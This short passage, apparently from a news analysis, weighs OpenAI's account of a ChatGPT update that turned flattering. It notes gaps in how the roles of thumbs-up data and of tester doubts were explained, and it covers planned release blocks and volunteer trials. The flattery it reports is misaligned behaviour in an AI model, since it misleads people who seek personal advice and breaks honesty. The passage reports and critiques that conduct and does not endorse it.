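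OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from those of the other changes in the update. It also doesn't show that a few experts are generally better judges than many users. Some testers worried about tone and style rather than flattery, and OpenAI has not reported how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. Those volunteers may include few of the people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said it had not fully recognised before the update.
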